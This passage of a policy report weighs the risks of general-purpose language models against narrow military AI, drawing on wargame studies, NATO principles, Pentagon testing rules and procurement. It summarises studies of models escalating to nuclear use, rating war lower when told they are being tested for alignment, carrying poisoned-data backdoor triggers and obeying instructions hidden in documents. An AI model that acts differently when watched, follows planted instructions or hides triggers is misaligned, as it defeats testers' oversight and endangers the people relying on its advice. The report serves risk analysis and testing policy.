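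Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users can control much of this behaviour. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider de-escalation first cut the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of the output to almost nothing cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. But if such a short instruction can have this effect, an officer who omits it gets more aggressive advice, and other wording might increase the aggression.

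More recent models still escalate in games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, so it could bluff. Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a random accident built into the simulation turned an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war. No model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

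GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear escalation than Payne did. It put multiple-choice questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged nearly 16 turns and so offered many chances to use a weapon. Payne's models also faced an opponent who hit back.

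The models in Jensen's experiment gave unstable answers. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Differences between languages are harder to defend. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

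Human players escalate too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with student teams in four crisis exercises. In the exercises with two rounds, both models and students tended to choose harsher actions in the second. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round ones. The models' written reasons were mostly about cooperation and stability, in contrast to the bluffing in Payne's games.

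Laboratory results may also look better than behaviour in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell.

Together, the experiments give good evidence that a model's advice on war changes with wording, deadline, client and chance. They give weak evidence of how often such advice would cause a war, because none of them put a real commander and staff between the model and the decision. They also can't settle whether general-purpose models are more dangerous than narrow systems, because a narrow system such as a ship detector can't play a wargame, and the evidence against narrow systems comes from real deaths in Iraq and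 Gaza.

### What an adversary can do with AI

NATO's most detailed warning, in paragraph 15, is about how others use AI. NATO lists disinformation, the "weaponization of gendered narratives", gender-based violence that technology makes easier, and information operations that use AI. It fears that these could affect elections, divide the alliance and demoralise its armed forces in a conflict. Palayer and Bruun treat such dangers separately from military uses of AI, and add that civilian models may help hackers and give malicious actors knowledge they need for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

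These risks come mainly from general-purpose models, because the same model can write propaganda in forty languages and attack software. Narrow tools, such as programs that only clone voices, also contribute. An ally can't reduce the danger by being careful about what it adopts, because an enemy could still forge a commander's orders even if the commander's headquarters gave up its own AI staff assistant.

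An assistant can take in false material that an adversary has produced. Khlaaf and colleagues describe a defence contractor, Primer Technologies, that advertised automatic targeting reports based on open sources such as news and social media, where adversaries plant false stories. An analyst might notice that twenty reports of a tank column all go back to one invented post, but a summary could make them look like they confirm each other.

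### Commercial models against purpose-built ones

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that militaries face added risks when they build on commercial foundation models. Their first concern is that an enemy could tamper with the training data. Developers copy much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can guarantee that malicious examples end up in web-scale datasets. A poisoned model may behave normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary tests could easily miss the problem. The people who grade a model's answers during later training could also corrupt it by deliberately rewarding bad answers.

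The same web data contains names, photographs and details of daily life. Attackers have extracted training data from models using only queries. Khlaaf and colleagues fear that an adversary could extract personal data from a commercial model to find and track soldiers and civilians. This concern extends beyond the military's own use of such models, because the personal data is in them whether or not an army buys them.

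The paper's supply-chain argument is probably the hardest to answer. Makers of safety-critical systems document every component and its origin so that customers can check for tampering. A language model's components include billions of web pages and the judgements of a large, mostly anonymous workforce. Further training on military data doesn't remove existing flaws, and researchers keep finding inputs that get past added safeguards. The paper therefore suggests that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models. It quotes the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who described commercial models as "not recommended for operational use cases".

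Khlaaf put the conclusion more strongly after the Pentagon awarded contracts to four frontier AI companies. In remarks to DefenseScoop that the AI Now Institute republished, she called commercial models a "much more significant safety and security threat" than purpose-built military ones. One of her examples was xAI's model Grok, which had praised Hitler after xAI changed its standing instructions. A vendor can change a model's behaviour overnight. A later section covers who controls such changes.

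*Mind the Gap* contains no experiment that compares the two types. It concedes that a foundation model trained by a military only for its own use would still make mistakes, and that attackers could still extract data through its answers. It recommends finding out whether anyone can build such a model without commercial sources, and whether it would be more accurate. An enemy can also influence some military training data. For example, when a navy trains a detector on images of enemy ships, the enemy decides where those ships sail and what they carry on deck.

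The main objection to purpose-built models is that they lag in capability. Task Force Lima advised the Pentagon to use commercial products and to concentrate its own research on military tasks that those products can't do well enough. It described the cost of computing and the long training times for advanced models as serious obstacles, and even its best pilot projects were short of computing power. A weaker assistant can also be dangerous because it may mistranslate an intercepted message that a better one would get right.

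This reply is much stronger for the staff assistant than for the ship detector. Finding ships doesn't require a frontier model, and Khlaaf and colleagues point out that models tailored to one military purpose can be more effective at their task. A ministry that wants the best performance in general office and planning work has to accept at least some of the risks of a commercial model.

### Haste and "imperfect alignment"

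Hegseth goes further in his January 2026 strategy, telling the department to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Here it could also mean agreement between Pentagon offices, since the preceding sentences, which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes, are about learning speed and adoption rates. Either way, Hegseth asks his subordinates to accept more error in exchange for speed.

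Moving slowly does carry risks. An opponent may field a useful system first, and Task Force Lima's worry about public chatbots shows that staff without an approved tool may use a worse one. But the sentence covers every use, although the balance of risks is different for a retirement speech than for a strike, and it gives no estimate of either risk.

Hegseth has applied the same reasoning to safeguards. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he says the department now treats barriers in "test and evaluation", among others, as "operational risks". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by how fast it adopts AI rather than how reliably the AI works. Khlaaf adds that proper testing usually takes much longer than the four frontier contracts allowed, and that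 the Pentagon had halved its office for operational testing.

Haste leaves less time to find the ways a system can fail and to teach operators about them, though it doesn't create new ones. It probably matters more for the staff assistant, because a new model can change performance on hundreds of tasks at once, while a navy can test a new ship detector on the old labeled images.

If a ministry trained its own language model on its own data, with no deadline, any risks that remained would have causes other than commercial origin or haste.

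| Risk | In the ministry's own language model | In a ship detector | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Remains | False detections, but no invented prose | Generality |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Remains | Absent | Generality |
| Use for untested tasks | Remains | Rare, since a new task takes engineering work | Generality |
| Poisoned web data | Mostly disappears | Present if a contractor adapted a commercial model | Commercial origin |
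| Untraceable supply chain | Mostly disappears | Present if a contractor adapted a commercial model | Commercial origin |
| Faults that a longer test would have found | Fewer | Present if the navy rushes | Haste |
| Overtrust by operators | Remains | Present | None of the three, though haste makes it worse |

Leakage has several causes. Staff who paste secrets into a public chatbot expose them to a commercial vendor, but aggregation would be a problem even in a model the ministry owned outright. Risks involving personal data are also hard to assign to one kind of system. Commercial models contain personal data because their makers copied the web, and Lavender, a narrow military system, was designed to rely on it.

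## Principles of responsible use and testing, applied to each kind

NATO's main safeguard against these risks is still the set of six principles that its defence ministers adopted in 2021. The allies committed themselves to follow them throughout the life of any AI application that they develop or consider deploying. NATO lists the commitments as follows:

| Principle | What the allies committed to |
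|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI applications in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply |
| Responsibility and accountability | Develop and use them with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and keep a human clearly responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make them "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, and through verification, assessment and validation by NATO or a member country |
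| Reliability | Give them "explicit, well-defined use cases", and test their safety, security and robustness within those use cases over the whole life cycle, including through established NATO or national certification |
| Governability | Develop and use them according to their intended functions, make sure that people can interact with them appropriately, watch for and avoid unintended consequences, and be able to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves |
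| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in development, in use and in data sets |

For both example systems, lawfulness depends on the use. A navy that uses its ship detector to count tankers in a harbour has few legal questions to answer. If it uses the same program to choose targets, humanitarian law requires the navy to distinguish warships from merchant ships, and a program that only finds ships can't do that. An officer can move the staff assistant from office work to targeting with a single sentence, so a lawyer can't settle its lawfulness just once, when it is bought.

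Making a person responsible for a system's output means more when that person can check it. A watch officer can look at a radar image and judge within seconds whether a bright spot is a ship. An officer who forwards an AI assistant's summary of 300 pages of intelligence reports is just as responsible for it, but can check it fully only by reading all 300 pages, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Most officers will probably check a few claims and trust the rest.

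Traceability is easier to achieve than explainability. A secure platform can record each prompt, the attached documents, the model version and the answer, so investigators can reconstruct what happened. They can also trace a detector's errors back to its training images if the navy owns those images. They usually can't do the same with a commercial language model, because the vendor keeps most of the training data secret.

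Governability includes the ability to switch a system off, which is more disruptive with a general-purpose system. If a commander turns off a ship detector, analysts go back to searching images by eye. Turning off a general-purpose assistant stops hundreds of kinds of work at once, so the commander may hesitate to do it over a fault in one of them. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task can also cause problems, for example if it has ordered the fuel but not the trucks.

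When discussing bias, NATO singles out personal traits such as gender and ethnicity. These traits hardly matter for a program that looks for hulls, but they matter for an assistant that drafts performance reports. Testers can give the assistant two files that differ only in the person's name and compare the drafts. But someone has to think of such a test for every task in which the assistant writes about people.

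### Reliability without a list of uses

Reliability is the hardest of the six principles to apply to a general-purpose model. A navy could write the use case for its ship detector in one sentence: find ships over 25 metres long in images from a particular satellite, in waves up to four metres high. Testers then know which images to collect, and operators know when conditions go beyond what was tested. Nobody can write such a sentence for the staff assistant. On a strict reading, the principle would forbid an open chat window, because its providers have not defined its uses. NATO evidently reads it less strictly, since its 2024 strategy calls for generative AI "as soon as possible".

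The usual answer is to approve each use rather than the model. A headquarters might approve the assistant for summarising English-language contracts of up to fifty pages, provided a contracting officer checks every date and sum against the original. Translating captured letters would need a separate approval, with its own test and a linguist to check the results. Approving each use fits NATO's wording, which applies to "applications". It also lets the headquarters keep its list of uses and its tests when it changes vendors.

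The method breaks down when users invent new uses, which the chat window lets them do at any time. An officer with approval to summarise intelligence reports may then ask which port the enemy will probably use next. That is forecasting, a use that nobody has tested or approved, and the officer may not notice the change. If one in 1,000 of GenAI.mil's three million potential users invented one new use a month, the Pentagon would have 3,000 a month to assess. Many would be duplicates, but someone would still have to identify them.

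A ministry can try to hold users to the list of approved tasks. It can replace the chat window with buttons for those tasks, but this turns the assistant into a set of narrow tools and gives up much of the reason for buying a general model. It can install a filter that refuses other requests, but the filter has to infer the purpose from the prompt and will sometimes be wrong. Or it can review the logs, but these reveal an unapproved use only after somebody has relied on it. A cruder rule would let staff use the assistant freely for anything that a person can easily check and undo, and require approval for the rest, though users would then decide which requests need approval.

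Armies already use general-purpose tools such as spreadsheets without a ministry approving each use, even though a spreadsheet error can send fuel to the wrong port. This precedent is a good argument for relaxed rules on language models in office work, but a much weaker one for target lists. A spreadsheet formula gives the same result every time, and a colleague can inspect it. A language model may do one task well and a similar one badly, with nothing in its prose to show the difference.

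### The Pentagon's testing sequence

The Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, divides testing into four parts. CDAO (2024) announced a framework for each in May of that year. Applied to the ship detector, they amount to this:

1. Model testing examines the program by itself, including its data, its biases, its resilience and any drift in performance over time.
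2. Human-systems integration testing is about the operators: whether they trust the detector too much or too little, and whether it overloads them.
3. Systems integration testing connects the detector to the satellite link, the ship's computers and the command network, and checks that everything works together securely.
4. Operational testing puts the whole system in realistic conditions, with a crew and possibly an opponent, to see whether it helps them do their job.

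The same four parts can also be applied to general-purpose models. A headquarters could take the staff assistant through them, and in the first part it would have to decide which of the assistant's tasks to test.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets detailed procedures for the later parts of this sequence for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in combat conditions. Developers use training data to fit the model and validation data to tune it. They share a test set with the testers so that both measure the same thing. The testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see. This set shares no items with the other data and includes some unfamiliar scenes and faulty inputs to test how the model handles them.

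Two of the manual's basic measures are recall and precision. Suppose the independent images contain 100 ships, and the detector marks 110 spots, of which 90 are ships. Its recall is 90%, because it found 90 of the 100 ships. Its precision is about 82%, because 90 of its 110 marks were right. If the navy lowers the score at which the detector marks a spot, recall usually rises and precision falls, so the navy has to decide whether missed ships or false marks are worse.

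Testers must evaluate a model again inside the complete system, even if it scored well in the laboratory, because engineers may compress it to fit an aircraft's computer, which can change its answers. They must also check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Live fire testing, which covers survivability and lethality, has to include poisoned data and inputs designed to fool the model. The programme manager has to set criteria for retesting the system after it enters service, and test organisations have to support monitoring that allows a return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

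None of these procedures covers the staff assistant, because paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Contractors typically train ship detectors this way. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a version that covers generative AI, although the existing one already requires test plans to allow for hallucinations.

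Here the two example systems do face different rules, and the general-purpose one faces fewer. But the manual's coverage doesn't depend strictly on how general a system is. The manual doesn't apply to a program that has learned to fly a drone by trial and error, even though the program has only one task, because it uses reinforcement learning. A ship detector that a contractor adapted from a foundation model is probably covered, since it doesn't generate content. More general Pentagon test rules may still apply to a language model inside a weapon.

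Even without the exclusion, testers would have trouble applying the manual to a commercial language model. Under the manual, they should have access to the training data and seek contracts that give them the model's architecture and trained parameters. Vendors of closed frontier models guard these as trade secrets. Without the training data, testers cannot prove that the independent test set is new to the model. But ministries, unlike the makers of public benchmarks, can write test questions from classified files that were never on the web.

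### The Generative AI Toolkit

Two days after the manual took effect, the Pentagon's AI office published a toolkit that fills part of the gap. The CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a version of the department's Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023, with much of the same content. The new toolkit takes project leaders through each stage of a product's development, with new or altered questions and 33 additional tools for the risks of generative AI. A prescreening guide helps them decide whether generative AI is the right technology for the task, since a unit that wants to add up fuel deliveries, for example, might only need a spreadsheet.

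The toolkit is much less strict than the manual. CDAO describes it as a "technical resource" for a "federated approach", in which each part of the department governs its own projects. The announcement mentions no minimum score and no official who could refuse approval. The toolkit also depends on having a project and someone to lead it. A project leader can work through the questions for a contract summariser, but nobody will do so for an officer's unplanned request to a model.

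It is unclear whether the toolkit is still in force. The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn it or confirmed that staff must use it. Trump's NSPM-11 cancelled Biden's NSM-25 and "associated guidance", but probably not the toolkit, which implements a separate Pentagon memo. Keeping the toolkit up to date may be the bigger problem. The office promised regular updates, and generative AI has changed a great deal since December 2024. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

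### Three thousand clean trials

Even with good procedures and enough staff, testing a general-purpose model takes far more work than testing a narrow one. Suppose a headquarters wants to show that its assistant fails at a task less than once in 1,000 tries. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a run with no failures, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the cutoff is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

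The table assumes that the assistant has forty approved uses and gets a new model every month. The Pentagon's rule on adopting new models within 30 days could produce that pace. The navy retrains its detector twice a year.

| | Ship detector | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Uses to test | 1 | 40 |
| Clean trials for each version | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| Versions a year | 2 | 12 |
| Clean trials a year | 6,000 | 1,440,000 |

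A computer can grade the detector because analysts have already marked the ships, but a person has to read the assistant's answers. At five minutes each, 1.44 million answers would take 120,000 hours, or nearly 70 people working full-time for a year.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but 3,000 images of the same storm on the same night are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Running one prompt 3,000 times likewise measures only the failure rate on that prompt. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble what users will submit, in the same proportions, and enemies deliberately break this assumption. An assistant may summarise 3,000 ordinary letters perfectly and still obey a hidden instruction in the next one, because an enemy searched for wording that works. Testing for such attacks requires people who try to break the system, however many ordinary trials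 have been run.

The figure of 1.44 million is too low in one respect, because the 95% confidence applies to each use separately. If all forty uses failed once in 1,000 tries, about two of them would still complete 3,000 trials without a failure. To be 95% confident about all forty at once, testers need roughly 6,700 trials without a failure for each use, or about 267,000 in total for every new version.

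Testers can avoid much of this work by matching the requirement to the stakes. If thirty of the forty uses are harmless enough for a limit of 1 in 100, they need only 300 trials each. The other ten still need 3,000 each, so the total for each version falls from 120,000 to 39,000. This is reasonable as long as those thirty uses remain harmless. The retirement speech and the target list then need different standards, even though the same model writes both.

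Automated grading reduces the human work but not the number of trials. A second language model can compare each summary with its original and flag the doubtful ones for a person. The grader makes mistakes too, and if it misses one failure in five, the testers need about 3,750 clean results instead of 3,000 to support the same limit. It may also have the same weaknesses as the assistant it grades, especially if both come from the same vendor, and in that case it will miss the failures the assistant makes most often. People therefore have to grade a random sample themselves to find out how accurate the grader is.

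Reusing earlier results is riskier. If an update changes little, testers might count each clean trial of the previous version as half a trial of the new one. Each use would then need 3,000 trials for the first version and 1,500 for each of the eleven later ones, or 780,000 a year for forty uses. But the half is only a guess about how much the update changed. Running the old questions again is safer. Testers don't have to write new questions, but they still have to grade the answers, and the method works only while the questions stay out of the vendor's training data.

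A headquarters often doesn't need such strict proof. If an assistant gets 12 in 100 hard questions wrong, as at least one leading model does, testers will see failures within the first few dozen trials, and 1,000 trials will measure the error rate to within about two percentage points. That is enough to show that a person has to check every answer. A ministry needs the strict proof if it wants to stop checking.

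### The four properties in NSPM-11

Trump's directive of June 2026 has its own list of requirements, which applies to all AI that the national security agencies adopt. The White House defines four properties:

- *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions".
- *Robustness* is the ability to keep up "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions.
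- *Steerability* is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives.
- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to correct it when necessary.

The directive's reliability principle resembles NATO's, except that it doesn't require anyone to write down the "given conditions" as a use case. Robustness suits the staff assistant better, because staff will certainly use it in ways that nobody intended. But the directive doesn't specify how far performance may fall in those cases, so a detector that finds only half the ships in a storm would still meet the requirement to keep up a level of performance.

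The definition of steerability makes most sense for a language model. A headquarters can shape an assistant's behaviour with standing instructions or further training, whereas a ship detector has one fixed objective and the navy would have to retrain it for another. The definition doesn't specify whose objectives count. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the directive by Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes steerability to mean that a system follows the commander's intent. But an assistant that readily follows instructions may also follow those that an enemy has hidden in a document, so making it more steerable could make it less robust.

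Controllability covers much of what NATO calls governability but doesn't explicitly mention deactivation, as NATO does. The four leave out explainability and NATO's concern with unintended bias, although another part of the directive forbids the agencies to build "ideological bias" into AI.

The White House also ordered standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEV&V). The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit them by 3 October 2026. Two White House officials review them before publication, "where appropriate". A plan for a test range was due by 3 September as part of a larger roadmap for computing facilities, and the range depends on money from Congress. The directive doesn't describe the range, but for a staff assistant it would presumably be a secure computer network with realistic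 files, invented crises and people playing the enemy.

Neither the methods nor the roadmap appears to be public as of early December. The agencies may have finished both in secret, since the order allows for classified methods. But contractors and allies have no published numerical definition of "robust".

### Who does the testing

Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute was responsible for the voluntary tests. It was a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory. Nguyen contrasts this with NSPM-11, under which the national security agencies build their own means of testing and make assurance a condition of the contract. A company that wants to sell to the Pentagon would have to accept these tests, whereas under NSM-25 it could decline without losing a sale.

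The two schemes test for different things, though. The institute was to look for dangers to the public, such as help with cyberattacks. An agency that buys an AI staff assistant mostly wants to know whether it does its job and stays under control. A model might be harmless to the public and still bad at summarising intelligence reports, or the reverse. In-house testing therefore adds to the old scheme more than it replaces it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, likewise finds more continuity than change between the two presidents' policies.

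Voluntary testing has also continued under Trump. His executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House announced that it had finished one. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of advanced models' hacking abilities. The White House did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The NSA has a key role, but its deputy director would not name the companies taking part, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported later that month.

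In July, NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers can't see that data beforehand, the platform would give civilian evaluators something like the Pentagon's independent test set. A good grade might help an agency choose between two models, but the agency would still need to test the model on its own files.

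NATO's plans are older and vaguer. In 2021 NATO wrote that national AI test centres "could support" its ambitions under DIANA, its then-planned accelerator for new defence technology. The centres were to develop best practices for the allies. NATO also promised risk or impact assessments before it deployed AI, and called for security certification with "stress-testing". Its revised strategy in 2024 still listed the main elements of an alliance-wide testing system as goals. Since then, NATO does not appear to have published a certification standard for AI, or any centre's results from testing a system against the six principles.

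A shared network would help most with narrow systems. A frigate looks much the same on radar off Norway as off Greece, so countries can use each other's test images, and no navy has to collect all 3,000 by itself. Tests of a staff assistant are less useful to other countries. A headquarters in Tallinn needs results in Estonian as well as English, and if both languages matter for all forty uses, it has eighty combinations of use and language to test. The allies could still share questions, grading programs and reports of failures.

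In the United States, the office that wrote the test manual has lost much of its staff. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed, and made it independent of the services whose weapons it assesses. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo of 27 May, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian posts. He argued that some of its work was redundant, had no legal basis and slowed delivery of the best systems to the troops.

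The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to watch, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach the troops with undocumented faults. The end of a support contract also disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months.

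GAO's counts for each division add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of the posts it lost. A letter from members of Congress to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) also cites GAO but gives the starting figure as 126, so the division counts may leave some posts out. The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

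Because the office oversees weapon programmes, these cuts are more likely to remove an independent check on a ship detector inside a missile than on an assistant that the Pentagon buys as a subscription. The assistant never had the manual's protection and would get it only when the office writes the procedures for generative AI promised in the manual. A smaller staff with more programmes each has less time to write them.

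Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual test reports from the office's website, according to the letter to Hegseth. A month later, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had ended the public reports. The Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a saving, which Hegseth's memo put at more than $300 million a year. Critics expect the cuts to lead to costly mistakes, which will be harder for them to confirm without the reports.

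## How each kind is bought and brought into service

A navy that wants a ship detector usually starts with a specific problem, such as having too few analysts to search all the radar images of a strait that ships cross at night. It writes down what it needs, a company builds or adapts a program, and testers compare the results with the written requirement. The order is usually reversed for an AI staff assistant. The ministry subscribes to an existing model, gives its staff accounts, and learns afterwards what they use it for.

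### NATO's route from need to product

NATO has organised its innovation work around military needs. Its defence planning process, which runs in four-year cycles, determines what forces the alliance needs and gives each country targets for its share. A country with a target for watching the sea can meet part of it with a ship detector. The 2024 AI strategy calls for AI commitments within this process, and NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) ties other new technology to the same targets.

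Start-ups can enter through DIANA, NATO's accelerator, which runs competitions on defence problems. A company with a ship detector could enter a challenge on maritime surveillance and try its program at one of DIANA's test centres. If the program does well, NATO can award it an "Innovation Badge", which shows how thoroughly the alliance has tested and vetted it. The company can then move to an Innovation Range, a permanent site for tests in realistic conditions, or to a Task Force X, which uses mature products alongside regular forces. NATO has completed the first of these task forces, in the Baltic.

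In July 2026 NATO published its first public list of needs for industry to meet, covering large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strikes, medical evacuation and logistics. An AI staff assistant would help a little with all five needs but isn't the obvious way to meet any of them.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, a month before Hegseth's AI strategy, with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025) announced that AI had reached every desktop in the Pentagon and at American bases around the world. It promised efficiency, experimentation and free training, but set no military requirement for the product to meet.

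In March 2026 Google added a tool that lets staff build their own AI agents. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026) cites a Pentagon source as saying that staff built more than 100,000 agents in five weeks, for jobs from analysing images to drafting reports. Officials have also used the platform to write reports to Congress, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026).

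The Pentagon also sends people out to look for uses for general-purpose models. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a task force that is streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. In July, the task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build agents. A narrow system such as a ship detector rarely needs such a team, because the navy ordered it for a known purpose.

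The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its generative AI portal, alongside Gemini, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over contract terms prevented this. The portal's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one of its first uses was filling in travel forms.

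Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to reach all classification levels, but by September it had not. All three products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September that frontier models would spread to the secret and top secret networks, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). Some classified systems already had such models through contractors' software. In May the department raised the number of frontier AI vendors allowed to work on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

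### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

GenAI.mil is one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the January 2026 strategy. Each has a single leader and a partner organisation that will use the results. Hegseth didn't specify which kind of AI each project should use, so the third column of this table is an inference from the project descriptions.

| Project | Purpose | Probable kind of AI | Known results |
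|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI | Mostly narrow, such as navigation and target recognition in drones | A test in January sent four drones at inflatable tanks; a second event, with 25 companies, was due in June |
| Agent Network | Battle management and decision support | Both: agents that work with existing command software | Launch in June with three regional commands |
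| Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulation | Either or both | No details |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Either or both | No details |
| Project Grant | Replacing static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Unclear | No details |
| GenAI.mil | Frontier models for all staff | General-purpose | About 1.7 million users by September |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for agents in office work | General-purpose | No details of the playbook |

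Agent Network is the project in which a general-purpose model comes closest to the use of force. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department says the network doesn't select or strike targets by itself. If so, it probably counts as decision support and needs no senior review under Directive 3000.09.

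All seven projects had to give a first demonstration, run by the people who would use the system, within six months, by 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. The claim that it made no statement is too broad, since the department had announced the launch of Agent Network in June. GenAI.mil also had over a million users well before July, which surely counts as a demonstration. But the Agent Network announcement doesn't prove that a command has used the system successfully, and for at least three of the other projects, the public record contains little beyond the aims in Hegseth's memo. The Pentagon may have held demonstrations in secret.

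### Thirty days, and a board to remove obstacles

Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables" the latest models to be in service within 30 days of public release, which is slightly looser than requiring them to be in service by then. The deadline is short because the best model keeps changing. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the effort, has called the Pentagon's past reliance on one model a mistake because the leading vendor can change every month.

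ChatGPT took much longer than 30 days to reach GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By June, OpenAI expected the service to start in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing.

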